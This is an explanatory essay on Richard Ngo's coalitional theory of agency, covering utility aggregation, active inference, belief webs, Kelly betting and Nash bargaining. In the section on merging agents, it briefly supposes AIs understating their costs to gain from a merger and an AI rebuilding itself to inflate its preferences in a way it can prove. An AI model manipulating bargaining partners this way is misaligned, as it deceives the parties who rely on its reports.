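# Active inference, geometric rationality and bargaining in Richard Ngo's scale-free theory of agency

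## What Ngo wants from a theory of agency, and why a weighted sum of utilities falls short

A theory of agency explains how something with beliefs and goals comes to act as it does. Economists have one in which people choose whatever they expect to give them the most utility on average. Some neuroscientists have another, in which a brain acts to make its own predictions come true. Both theories treat a single agent as the basic unit. Richard Ngo wants a theory with no preferred unit, which would apply equally to the competing parts of a person's mind, to the whole person, to companies and to countries. No such theory exists yet. In a series of essays from 2024 to 2026, Ngo borrows heavily from other people's mathematics and makes a fairly specific objection to the approach most people would try first, a weighted sum of utilities.

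Ngo worked on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) at DeepMind and on governance at OpenAI before going independent, according to the profile *Richard Ngo* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS describes his current interest as how subagents combine into robust larger agents and how those agents change their subagents' values.

A subagent is a part of a larger agent that has roughly consistent beliefs and goals of its own. Requiring strict consistency yields tiny subagents, such as someone's beliefs and desires about a single object, while a looser standard lets a whole ideology count as one. In March 2025 Ngo set out his aim of finding one mathematical framework for both understanding and influencing the world. He wants it to be scale-free, meaning that it holds equally for an agent, its parts and the groups it belongs to. In the resulting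 picture, which he calls coalitional agency, agents consist of subagents that compete and cooperate, and these have subagents in turn. Marvin Minsky presented the core of this idea in *Society of Mind* (1986) but left no formal theory. Ngo's 2024 essay *Coalitional agency* gives two examples: Ngo himself, an adult who still honours the wishes of his younger selves, and the United States, a coalition of states that has bargained over states' rights ever since it formed. By *Agents as webs of beliefs* (2026), he hoped to treat even the individual agent as emergent, a densely connected region in one enormous web of beliefs.

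One reader of the March 2025 essay doubted that nature is scale-free in this way. The organs and drives of one animal live or die together, so evolution pushes them hard towards cooperation, whereas separate animals in a group have partly separate fates and good reason to compete as well. That difference seems real, but a scale-free theory can allow for it, because the theory needs the same laws at each level, not the same amount of cooperation. One theory of bargaining can likewise cover both a happy marriage and a trade war. The mathematics will still have to include the degree to which the parts share a fate.

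### Expected utility, for one agent

An expected utility maximiser has a probability distribution over outcomes and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. It picks the option with the highest average utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that this behaviour follows from four axioms about preferences between lotteries. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the axioms in plain words. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). No outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, decides the choice (continuity). Mixing the same third lottery into two options in the same proportion does not change which one the agent prefers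 (independence).

The utility numbers come from preferences over gambles. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana scores 1 and a coconut 0. If the person is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble that gives a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise, the strawberry's utility is p. So a utility function reflects attitudes to risk, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. Both facts matter when people add utilities together.

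Ngo has two complaints about this picture even for a single agent. It treats beliefs and goals as separate, although an agent builds both out of the same concepts, and concepts change. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval theist whose overriding goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who then learns that neither souls nor heaven exist. The axioms don't specify what this person should want next. If the goal stays fixed anyway, the theist's conduct will depend on more and more contorted hypotheticals in which God exists after all.

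The other complaint is that maximisation is a poor fit for agents that learn. Theorists usually picture it as a search through a fixed menu of options, which suits one-off choices. An agent that learns as it goes relies largely on heuristics and habits that have worked before, and it is hard to derive a neat utility function from those. Ngo raised a related worry in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), where he called utility functions "global but shallow" because they score every possible world but can do so only by looking at simple features of it. Completeness also requires an agent to be able to compare any two gambles. The architect of a cathedral may have a rich idea of how each part should serve the whole, but no answer to whether a 30% chance of one cathedral is better than a 60% chance of another.

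None of this refutes expected utility as a standard for an ideal agent. In the comments on the LessWrong post *We are confused about agency*, one commenter argued that the expected-utility paradigm has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one exists. The post's author replied that maximisation works quite well for ideal agents, and that nothing guarantees an elegant theory of limited agents, because different models may suit different aspects of agency. Ngo is trying to find such a theory despite this doubt.

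### Harsanyi's theorem, for a group

Suppose several expected utility maximisers merge into one agent that also maximises expected utility. The standard account of what this agent wants comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi showed that, on mild-looking assumptions, the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

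U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions, the w's are fixed weights, and c is a constant that never affects a choice. Each member and the group must satisfy the four axioms, and the group must also respect unanimity. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses a weak form of unanimity, which requires only that the group be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. This allows negative weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger form, which also requires the group to prefer one option to another if at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference. This makes every weight positive. Everyone must also use the same probabilities.

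The proof for two people is short, and this version adapts Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's. Alice and Bob may each get a slice of cake or nothing. In one coin toss, heads gives both of them a slice and tails gives neither anything. In another, heads gives a slice to Alice alone and tails gives one to Bob alone. Each has a 50% chance of a slice either way, so neither cares which toss they get, and the group must not care either. The group values a toss at the average of its two results, so if the group's utility U is zero when nobody gets cake, then U(both) = U(Alice alone) + U(Bob alone). When only Alice's share is at stake, unanimity makes the group rank lotteries exactly as she does, so U(Alice alone) is her own utility times some constant. The same is true for Bob, and these constants are the weights in the sum.

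Someone might well prefer the toss in which Alice and Bob win or lose together, because the other toss always leaves one of them with nothing. A group that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions cannot have this preference for fairness.

Even if a coalition loosens the unanimity condition a little, its utility function must still be close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proved that if the group still maximises expected utility, and never ranks a unanimously favoured option more than ε below its rival, then its utility function stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum.

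The assumption of shared probabilities is much harder to defend. Pitis notes that the theorem fails when members use their own subjective probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) link that failure to a conflict between respecting unanimous preferences before the facts are known and judging outcomes by a sound rule afterwards. A society might want to do both, but it can do so only under risk, where the probabilities are given, and not under ordinary uncertainty. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's goals by a single agreed distribution, but then someone needs the authority to impose it. Ngo's subagents are clusters of beliefs as well as goals, and they routinely disagree about facts, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply to the coalitions he cares about most. He nevertheless leads with a different argument, which is about cake.

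### The cake

Alice and Bob each have utility equal to their share of one cake. If Alice gets a share s, Bob gets 1 − s, and with weights a and b the merged agent's utility is

as + b(1 − s) = b + (a − b)s.

That is a straight line in s. If a is larger than b, Alice gets the whole cake, and if a is smaller, Bob does. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same and the merged agent has no preference. Ngo dislikes all three results. Bob would refuse the first, Alice would refuse the second, and the third is so fragile that the slightest inducement would lead the agent to give everything to one side. They could toss a coin for the cake, but a maximiser has no reason of its own to do so, because a toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, which is never more than the better one. Whoever loses the toss will also want to back out.

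Much of the all-or-nothing division comes from assuming that utility is linear in cake, and little of it comes from adding utilities. Suppose instead that Alice's and Bob's utilities are the square roots of their shares, so that each extra bite is worth less than the one before. If Alice's share is s and the weights are equal, the merged agent maximises √s + √(1 − s), which peaks at s = ½ with a value of about 1.41, compared with 1 if either of them gets everything. If Alice's weight is doubled, she gets four fifths of the cake and Bob still gets one fifth.

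In the comments on Ngo's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the example feels bad only because readers do not imagine *really* linear agents. A linear Alice values half a cake for certain and an even chance of a whole one equally, and she will take the gamble if its expected payoff is even slightly larger. A merged agent that weighs the two agents equally can therefore bake for whichever is cheaper to serve. Suppose a budget makes 1.1 cakes for one of them and 1 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget evenly gives each an average of 0.525 cakes, while spending it all on the cheaper one gives each an average of 0.55. Both should therefore agree in advance to the second arrangement, even though they know one of them will get no cake.

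The commenter cousin_it made a more general argument. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements in which no party can gain without another losing. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, planning a merger would surely insist on reaching it, since both could do better than any merger that falls short of it, and any merger on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Each possible merger is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility, A, on one axis and Bob's, B, on the other. Tossing a suitably weighted coin between two mergers reaches any point on the straight line between them, so the attainable points form a region with no dents. This means that, for any point on the frontier, there is a straight line through it that has the whole region on one side. The line has the equation aA + bB = k, where neither a nor b is negative because the frontier slopes downwards. The merger at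 that point has aA + bB equal to k and every other attainable merger has at most k, so the chosen merger maximises that weighted sum.

With square-root utilities, the frontier is a quarter circle, and each choice of weights picks out one division of the cake. With linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line, and every point on it has the same equally weighted sum. The even split maximises that sum, but so does every other point on the frontier. cousin_it expected realistic agents, whose preferences are more complicated than wanting one cake, to face curved frontiers, and left the choice of a point on the frontier to bargaining.

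### What survives

Ngo accepted Greenblatt's points and rewrote the passage. His argument now depends on what happens when the merger is even slightly less than ideal. If the merged agent bakes for whoever is easier to serve, both parties have a reason to understate how hard they are to serve. The party left with nothing gains by breaking the deal. The deal also covers only the situations Alice and Bob anticipated, and agents who merge permanently will meet many others.

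Ngo replied to cousin_it with the example of a marriage. A couple could in principle reach the Pareto frontier by making one spouse dictator, with instructions to weigh the other's interests. Few people would agree to be the other spouse, because the dictator would have no incentive to keep weighing their interests once in power. Couples and democracies therefore divide power and accept the resulting waste.

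Another commenter proposed a technical fix that originated with Tim Freeman. One AI could prove what its source code is by letting both sides jointly watch the construction of a replacement that runs that code, and then giving the replacement all its resources. Ngo answered that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, and an opaque neural network doesn't contain one. He added that it might even backfire, because an agent could rebuild itself to be furious whenever it goes without cake, and then truthfully prove that it is. The reply was that AIs able to open themselves to inspection would have good reason to do so, since they would gain more from honest mergers. Much of the dispute depends on how far such inspection can go, which is an open technical question.

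Even when nobody lies, an agent that maximises a weighted sum can fail to follow its own plans. Pitis describes an agent that adds up two objectives, work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day and loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 a day and loses only a tenth. Working for ever scores 3.00, playing for ever scores 1.00, and playing today then working for ever scores 3.20. So the agent plays today, planning to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever and scores only 1.00. Pitis proves that when members discount the future at different rates, no merged agent can satisfy the four axioms, respect unanimous indifference and still want tomorrow what it planned today, unless its rewards depend on what it has already done. A merged agent that keeps track of its past choices can stick to the better plan.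 This fits Ngo's emphasis on commitments, since the parties settle the efficient plan at the start and then keep to it.

So the cake does not show that adding utilities is unworkable in principle. Given known utilities, agreed probabilities, an enforceable contract and a full list of contingencies, Greenblatt and cousin_it are right. Ngo's narrower claim survives, the one about mergers that the parties could actually build and police. Even there the ruler argument keeps a foothold: among the procedures that Alice and Bob can trust, an efficient one still maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, provided they may also toss a coin between procedures. But its separate decisions need not. A couple who cut every cake down the middle, because neither believes the other about costs, may be doing as well as they can while passing up trades that a maximiser of the sum would take. Ngo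 reads such cases as hints that expected utility is the wrong foundation, where his critics see the friction that any idealised theory meets. (The researcher Scott Garrabrant, on whom Ngo leans here, goes further and rejects the independence axiom itself.)

Ngo then takes two approaches. In the first, he starts with expected utility maximisers and has them bargain over an incentive-compatible way of making decisions, meaning one in which each participant does best by reporting honestly and following the rules. In the second, he starts with active inference, which represents goals as predictions, and asks how the subagents inside a single agent could settle their conflicts. He conjectures that the two approaches converge.

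## Active inference: goals treated as predictions

Ngo's second approach starts with predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience that says an individual brain constantly predicts its own inputs in layers. The lowest layer predicts the signals coming from the senses, the next predicts the activity of the lowest, and so on up to layers that represent abstract ideas such as "animal". Predictions travel down the layers and prediction errors travel back up, and what a person perceives is a compromise between the two. Ngo's March 2025 essay gives the example of a picture that looks at first like meaningless blotches. When a viewer is told that the picture does make sense, their brain keeps sending that prediction down to the layers that pick out shapes until those layers detect a dog, and the viewer can't unsee it afterward.

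Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, extends this to action. A brain can remove a prediction error either by revising the prediction or by moving the body to make the prediction true. On this account, someone who reaches for a cup of tea first predicts the feeling of an arm moving towards it. The prediction is false, but the brain holds it too strongly to revise it, so the muscles move until it is true. Ngo took from this a definition of a goal as a belief so rigid that it is easier to change the world than to change the belief. This makes goals and beliefs the same kind of thing, whereas expected utility theory treats them as different kinds.

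People often conflate predictive processing, active inference and the free-energy principle, and Ngo had to correct his own usage in 2026. Predictive processing holds only that the brain is always making predictions. The core idea of active inference is that some of those predictions control action. The much more general free-energy principle holds that anything that keeps itself within its characteristic states behaves as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. This is close to a tautology and doesn't specify how any particular brain works. The full theory of active inference combines all of these ideas with a formula for choosing plans. In episode 32 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024), the researcher Jan Kulveit called the field very ambitious because its proponents claim, roughly, to have a general theory of agency in living systems. Ngo likes the core idea but has said more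 than once that the full formalism confuses him.

### Two kinds of free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to what it will observe. The model also covers things that the agent can't observe directly, such as whether there is milk in a closed fridge. Write s for the hidden state, o for the observation, and P(o, s) for the probability that the model gives to the two together. The agent's current beliefs about s are Q(s). The variational free energy of those beliefs is

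F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)] = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o),

with the sum running over the hidden states. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. D[Q ‖ P] is the average of ln(Q/P), weighted by Q, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So the first term measures how far the agent's beliefs are from the ones Bayes' rule would give it after seeing o, and the second measures how surprising o was. The agent can reduce the first by thinking, but it can reduce the second only by acting, so that it observes something else. F is useful because exact Bayesian reasoning is usually too much work, whereas an agent can adjust Q step by step until F stops falling.

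Planning needs a score for observations that haven't happened yet. This is the expected free energy of a plan a:

G(a) = − Σ Q(o|a) ln P(o|C) − Σ Q(o|a) D[Q(s|o, a) ‖ Q(s|a)].

Both sums run over possible observations, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest G. Q(o|a) is the probability the agent gives to observing o under the plan. P(o|C) is the probability of o in its preferred distribution, which describes the observations it would like to have (C is only a label for preferences). The first term is small when the plan leads to what the agent wants. The second contains the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state, which lowers G. A plan to stay in a dark room does poorly on both terms, because the agent prefers to eat and would learn nothing there. This answers an old worry that an agent bent on avoiding surprise would lock itself in such a room.

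Researchers have not settled on a single formula. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) compares this one with an alternative that adds a reward for keeping the agent's future observations varied.

### Expected utility as a special case

In March 2025 Ngo wrote that active inference includes expected utility maximisation as a special case, if one sets aside the value of information. To see why, drop the second term of G and call ln P(o|C) the utility of o. What remains is minus the expected utility of the plan, so the plan with the lowest G is the one with the highest expected utility. It also works in reverse. Given utilities for a finite list of outcomes, raise e to the power of each utility and divide by the total. The results are probabilities, and their logarithms are the original utilities minus a constant, which never affects a choice. (Averages of logarithms also turn up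 in betting and bargaining, which is part of why Ngo finds this reading natural.)

The dropped term does more than its name suggests. One might expect it to vanish when nothing is hidden, because there would be nothing left to find out. But suppose the agent will see the outcome in full, so that o and s are the same. Seeing o raises the agent's belief in it from Q(o|a) to 1, and the divergence between those two states of belief is −ln Q(o|a). The less likely the outcome was, the more the agent learns from it. Putting this into the formula gives

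G(a) = Σ Q(o|a) ln [Q(o|a) / P(o|C)] = D[Q(o|a) ‖ P(o|C)].

A plan now scores best when its outcomes occur in the preferred proportions. The agent is matching a distribution rather than maximising some property of the outcomes.

Suppose an agent's preferred distribution is 80% tea and 20% coffee. It can use a machine that always serves tea, or a faulty one that serves tea 80% of the time and coffee otherwise. The utility of tea is ln 0.8, or −0.22, and that of coffee is ln 0.2, or −1.61. An expected utility maximiser uses the good machine, because its utility is −0.22 and the faulty one's averages −0.50. An active inference agent uses the faulty machine, because the drinks it serves have zero divergence from the preferred distribution, compared with 0.22 for the good machine.

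No utility function over drinks could produce this choice, because the agent violates the independence axiom by preferring a lottery between the drinks to getting either one for certain. The merged agent that Alice and Bob considered building had no reason of its own to toss a coin for the cake. An active inference agent would have a reason if its preferred distribution gave each of them an even chance of the cake. But it would value the toss only because it matched that distribution, not because Alice and Bob deserve equal treatment.

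The difference shrinks as preferences get stronger. If the preferred distribution is 99% tea, the good machine scores 0.01 and the faulty one 0.43, so the agent chooses the good machine. Doubling every utility therefore makes an active inference agent less keen on variety, because it turns odds of 4 to 1 on tea into 16 to 1. The same change has no effect on an expected utility maximiser, for which the unit of utility is arbitrary.

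Defenders of the information term see it as one of the theory's main attractions. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa et al. (2024) point out that researchers who train AI systems by reward have always had to add heuristics to get intelligent behaviour, whereas active inference has curiosity built in. Kuhn replies that an expected utility maximiser will also look for information when it is useful, and shows this with a standard test, a maze with two arms. One arm holds a reward worth 1 and the other a punishment worth −1. A cue elsewhere shows which is which, and the agent has two moves. If it can't leave an arm once inside, guessing is worth 0 on average and checking the cue first is worth 1, so a maximiser that compares whole plans checks the cue. If it can correct a wrong guess, guessing yields 2 or 0 and checking yields 1, so a risk-neutral maximiser is indifferent and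 a risk-averse one still checks. The information term adds a preference for information that serves no further purpose.

Kuhn also offers a case in which active inference does worse. A paraglider can try a safer mountain, with a 60% chance of reaching a 1 km summit, or a riskier one, with a 40% chance of reaching 1.5 km. Failure on either leads to a chasm. If the preferred distribution depends only on height in the usual way, active inference rates the two plans equally, because both have an average height of 0.6 km and equally unpredictable outcomes. A cautious utility maximiser takes the safer mountain. Active inference could do the same if the preferred distribution included caution, although Kuhn thinks such personal utilities fit poorly with the theory's roots in physics. Ngo's derivation allows them, since it derives the utilities from whatever distribution the agent prefers.

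### Goals that compete inside one agent

Ngo complained in 2025 that, as far as he knew, nobody could yet describe how the goals within one active inference agent bargain and compete with each other, as economists can for utility maximisers. He thinks such a description is essential, because the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal of the same person, and any goal that can learn from experience will develop ways to win or avoid those conflicts. A theory in which an agent's goals cooperate with each other, and the agent acts strategically only towards other agents, also treats one level as special, so it isn't scale-free.

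Other researchers have partly filled this gap for separate agents. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) models games between active inference agents, each of which keeps beliefs about the others' internal states and uses them to plan. One could relabel the players as parts of a single mind, which would make strategy within an agent no harder to model than strategy between agents. But the simulations showed that the expected free energy of the whole group is not always minimised. Agents that each follow active inference therefore need not form a larger agent that follows it too, and a scale-free theory has to explain what they form instead. Kulveit had earlier informally sketched the human mind as a collection of predictive subagents, without a precise rule for combining their goals.

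Friston and others have also modelled conflict within one agent. Visalli's *A promising new foundation for conflict and control* comments on their account of how deliberation competes with habit. In that account, the agent balances the two by adjusting precision, roughly the confidence it places in a signal. A habit in such a model can't act strategically, for example by exaggerating to gain more weight. So Ngo's complaint still holds, but only for parts that can act strategically, not for inner conflict in general.

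Ngo may also have given active inference too much credit elsewhere. In 2025 he praised it for explaining how beliefs and goals build up over time, which expected utility theory takes for granted. *Active Inference and Psychology of Goals* argues that active inference cannot explain how goals grow, mainly because its generative model is closed. An agent can shift probability among the possibilities in the model, but a new possibility has to come from outside it. Ngo's medieval theist, who learns that there is no heaven, needs such a new possibility. This criticism may be too strong, because active inference researchers have methods for revising a model's structure, but the basic formulas above don't include them.

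### From goal-models to belief webs

By February 2026 Ngo himself was less happy with generative models. In *On Goal-Models* he kept the idea that a goal is the same kind of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. This makes it possible to talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, which utility functions don't allow. But he compared defining a world-model as a generator of observations to defining a parliament as a generator of laws, which is technically right but leaves out the bargaining. He suspects that a world-model consists of many small, partial models that often disagree, and he wants to know how they produce a single prediction.

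The same essay distinguishes steering towards a goal from choosing between plans. A rocket locked on a target checks its course and corrects it, without scoring every possible way of missing. A chief executive keeping a company on track does something similar. A school student who hopes to become a chief executive is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and must first choose a plan. Ngo suggests that even this choice may be a kind of steering, because people pick the plans that best maintain an identity such as "I'm successful".

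Identity has a larger role in Ngo's later essay on belief webs, in which each belief is usually consistent with its neighbours but not with the whole web. In that essay, an action is a belief that comes true because the agent holds it. For example, the nervous system picks up the belief "I will move my arm" and moves the arm. This offers a natural explanation for procrastination, because someone can judge that an action is best and still not believe they are the sort of person who will do it. A former alcoholic who builds a strong identity around sobriety uses the same mechanism to stay sober.

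Ngo uses a race to test the idea that goals are also beliefs. A runner has a 36% chance of winning next month if they train this month, and a 4% chance otherwise. The runner believes they have a 25% chance of training, so their overall chance of winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 12%. Ngo then represents the goal of winning as an artificially high belief in winning, 28%. If the 36% and 4% stay fixed, the runner's beliefs are consistent again only if the chance of training rises to 75%, since 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 28%. Because the belief about training is self-fulfilling, this change makes the runner much more likely to train.

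Ngo sees two faults in this: a runner who wants to win should always train, and the 75% is arbitrary. He attributes the 75% to the runner's initial belief about training, but the calculation doesn't use that belief. The figure follows from the choice of 0.28. The initial belief does matter in a closely related method, in which an agent assumes that it will win and infers what it probably did beforehand. Bayes' rule happens to give 75% here as well (0.25 × 0.36 ÷ 0.12), but a runner whose initial belief was 50% would get 90%. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* described AI systems called decision transformers that work like this, and noted that they don't reliably pick the action most likely to bring about the desired result.

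The other fault is more serious. No amount of training makes winning more than 36% likely. If the goal is a belief that winning is 50% likely, no action can make that belief consistent with the runner's other beliefs, so one of those has to change. The runner may come to overrate the training, and that error can then distort any belief that depends on it.

The full theory of active inference largely avoids both problems. It keeps the preferred distribution separate from the predictions, so wanting to win does not inflate the runner's estimate of the chance of winning. If the preferred chance of winning is 90%, the divergence is 0.86 with training and 2.05 without, so the runner trains. The 75% result recurs only when the preference is weak. If the preferred chance is 28%, training with a probability of 75% reduces the divergence to exactly zero, for the same reason that the faulty drinks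 machine did.

But an agent with one distribution for what it expects and another for what it wants is close to an expected utility maximiser, and it lacks the unity of goals and predictions that attracted Ngo. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen has similarly objected that active inference models, once someone works them out in detail, are nearly equivalent to expected utility maximisation. The examples above support him when preferences are strong. Ngo doubted that the active inference literature had solved his two problems, but added that he was still confused about the full formalism and could be missing something important.

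### Drives and anchors

Ngo's repair is to keep a single web of beliefs but let all of them change. A drive is a force that pulls a belief upwards, and an anchor is the force of evidence that holds it in place. The web settles where the two balance. A drive towards winning the race pulls on every belief connected with winning. Evidence anchors the 36% and the 4%, so they barely move. Little anchors the belief about training, because whatever value it takes will turn out to be true, so it can rise almost to certainty.

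A small model shows how this could work. In it, a drive of strength d adds d times the belief in winning to the web's score, and each of the two anchored beliefs subtracts k/2 times the square of its distance from the evidence. For any positive d, the score is highest when the runner is certain to train. The belief in winning after training then settles at 0.36 + d/k, where 0.36 is the value the evidence supports. The runner is badly deluded when d/k is 0.1, which raises the belief to 0.46, but still trains when d/k is 0.001 and the belief is 0.361.

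Ngo therefore defines a fully rational agent as the limiting case in which drives become arbitrarily small relative to anchors. He hopes to recover a utility function from the agent's choices in that limit. He credits the idea to the researcher davidad, who called it "nilpotent preferences".

The limit works only if nothing anchors the belief about training. A runner who has skipped training for years has good evidence that they will skip it again, and Ngo lists old habits among the things that shape people's predictions of what they will do. If that evidence anchors the belief even slightly, a small enough drive will not overcome it, and the runner will stay at home. This is plausible as a description of people, but a definition of full rationality needs some reason why evidence about an agent's past should not constrain its future actions.

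Drives also change what counts as a goal. Mateusz Bagiński objected that if goals are just rigid beliefs, then addictions and biases are goals too. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, which came out of a project that Ngo mentored, partly accepts this, since it explains both goals and cognitive biases as the work of predictors that minimise surprise. In a belief web, by contrast, "I'll finish my dissertation soon" is a goal because it responds to drives, such as inborn pulls towards feeling pleasure and avoiding stress. This excludes biases that are merely stubborn, but still includes wishful thinking and an addict's expectation of the next drink. Ngo accepts that goals and pure beliefs differ only in degree.

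Ngo also worries that a belief web could get stuck. Suppose the runner must both train and register to have any chance of winning, but is certain of doing neither. Raising only one of these beliefs would not make winning more likely, so a drive towards winning would not strengthen either. Abram Demski's decision theory FixDT avoids this problem by finding every self-consistent set of beliefs and choosing the best, but Ngo wants to avoid that kind of global search. He tentatively suggests that the web could instead explore hypothetical situations without interference from its current beliefs, then shift gradually towards a better one.

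## Geometric rationality: Kelly betting, Nash bargaining and the independence axiom

A mind with several drives, a couple and a country all need some way to divide control. Maximising the sum of linear utilities tends to give one side everything. In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) suggested, roughly, that people should multiply utilities instead. The name covers a cluster of techniques that tend to maximise the geometric expectation, including Kelly betting, a rule for how much to stake, and Nash bargaining, a rule for sharing the gains from an agreement. Ngo credits Garrabrant's essays as a significant influence on coalitional agency.

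Where the ordinary expectation adds up probability-weighted values, the geometric expectation raises each value to the power of its probability and multiplies the results:

G[f] = f(x₁)^p₁ × f(x₂)^p₂ × … × f(xₙ)^pₙ = exp[p₁ ln f(x₁) + p₂ ln f(x₂) + … + pₙ ln f(xₙ)].

The two forms are equal because logarithms turn products into sums. The exponential function always increases, so the option with the highest expected logarithm also has the highest geometric expectation. For an even chance of $1 or $100, the ordinary expectation is $50.50 and the geometric expectation is $10. If any possible value is zero, the geometric expectation is zero, and negative values aren't allowed.

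### Kelly betting

Suppose a bettor has $100, knows that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, and can bet on it at even odds. If they stake a fraction f of their money on heads, heads multiplies their wealth by 1 + f and tails multiplies it by 1 − f. Average wealth is highest if they stake everything every time. Over ten tosses, this multiplies average wealth by about six, but the bettor goes broke unless all ten land heads, which has a probability of 0.6%.

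John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a different rule in 1956. It maximises the geometric expectation of wealth, which here is

G = (1 + f)^0.6 × (1 − f)^0.4.

This is highest when f is 0.2, so the bettor stakes 20% of their wealth, which grows by about 2% a round. After a hundred rounds with sixty heads, they have about $750. If they staked 40% each time, they would slowly lose money over the same run, even though every bet is favourable.

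The usual argument for Kelly betting is that, over enough rounds, it almost certainly beats staking any other fixed fraction of one's wealth. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* questions the strength of this argument. Kelly's derivation in effect finds the best stake for a run of coin flips with exactly the expected number of heads. Most long runs are close to that, but the best stake for a typical run need not be the best on average. Someone who values every dollar equally should also count the very rare runs in which larger bets pay an enormous sum.

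Another argument from Garrabrant applies even to a single toss. He thinks of the bettor as acting for two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. The heads self has a 60% chance of existing, so it owns $60 and bets all of it on heads. The tails self owns $40 and bets it on tails. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, which leaves a net bet of $20 on heads, the same as Kelly's stake. On this view, a bettor who stakes the full $100 on heads has taken $40 that belonged to the tails self.

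The rule works the same way for groups, as Ngo's scale-free theory requires. Suppose Garrabrant makes this bet alongside a friend who also has $100 but is 90% sure of tails. By the same reasoning, the friend puts $80 on tails, so the pair have a net $60 on tails. Marge has $200 and thinks the two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% chance and also puts $60 on it. If the coin lands heads, Garrabrant has $120 and his friend has $20, six times less. If Marge updates by Bayes' rule, she will also trust Garrabrant six times as much as his friend. If all three had tried to maximise average wealth, the pair's bets would have cancelled out, while Marge would have put all $200 on tails.

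This result requires fair odds on both sides. If a winning bet pays only 95 cents on the dollar, the two selves waste money by betting against each other. They end up with $117 after heads or $78 after tails. A single bet of $17.89 on heads would still leave $117 after heads, but $82.11 after tails. To avoid the waste, the selves have to make a deal, and Garrabrant has them use Nash bargaining.

### Nash bargaining

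The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the agreement that maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u_A and u_B are Alice's and Bob's utilities under the agreement, and d_A and d_B are what they get without one. The square root of this product is the geometric expectation of the gain for someone who has an even chance of being Alice or Bob. If one party has more power, that party's gain gets a larger exponent.

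With the linear cake, if neither gets anything without a deal, the product of their gains is s(1 − s), where s is the other person's share and Bob gets the rest. This is highest when each gets half. If Bob could get a fifth of the cake on his own, the product would be s(0.8 − s), and he would end up with 60%.

The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of each party's utility. If Bob gets a utility of ten from a whole cake and Alice gets one, maximising the sum of their utilities gives Bob the whole cake. Maximising the lower of the two utilities gives Alice ten elevenths, because her utility is lower than Bob's until she has that much. The Nash solution still gives them half each, since multiplying every product of their utilities by ten doesn't change which one is largest. Garrabrant proved that if each party's utility is rescaled to equal 1 at the Nash solution, that solution maximises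 both the average and the minimum utility.

Unlike a weighted sum, the rule can also favour a coin toss. If Alice and Bob can't cut the cake, giving it to one of them makes the product zero, but a fair toss gives each an expected utility of one half and a product of one quarter.

### Which average breaks the axioms

A single agent can maximise a geometric expectation without violating expected utility theory. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) shows that an agent that maximises the geometric expectation of a quantity V also maximises the ordinary expectation of ln V, so it satisfies all four axioms. Kelly betting is therefore compatible with expected utility, as Garrabrant accepts, because it is what someone does if their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A commenter on *Should we maximize the geometric expectation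 of utility* objected that the phrase makes no sense, since utility is by definition the thing whose ordinary expectation an agent maximises. For a single agent with one function, this objection is essentially right.

This also helps explain why log-probability looks like a natural utility in active inference. A bettor who divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign, at the same fixed odds for every outcome, ends up with wealth proportional to the probability they gave to what actually happened, so the logarithm of their wealth is the logarithm of that probability plus a constant. Similarly, an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its preferred probabilities maximises their geometric expectation. But the agent is still averaging a single function, so this alone gives it no reason to be fair to anyone.

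The break with expected utility comes from using both kinds of average. Garrabrant calls a preference between lotteries geometrically rational if there are utility functions u₁ to uₙ, with values between 0 and 1, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, such that the agent ranks every lottery L by

V(L) = E_L[u₁]^w₁ × E_L[u₂]^w₂ × … × E_L[uₙ]^wₙ.

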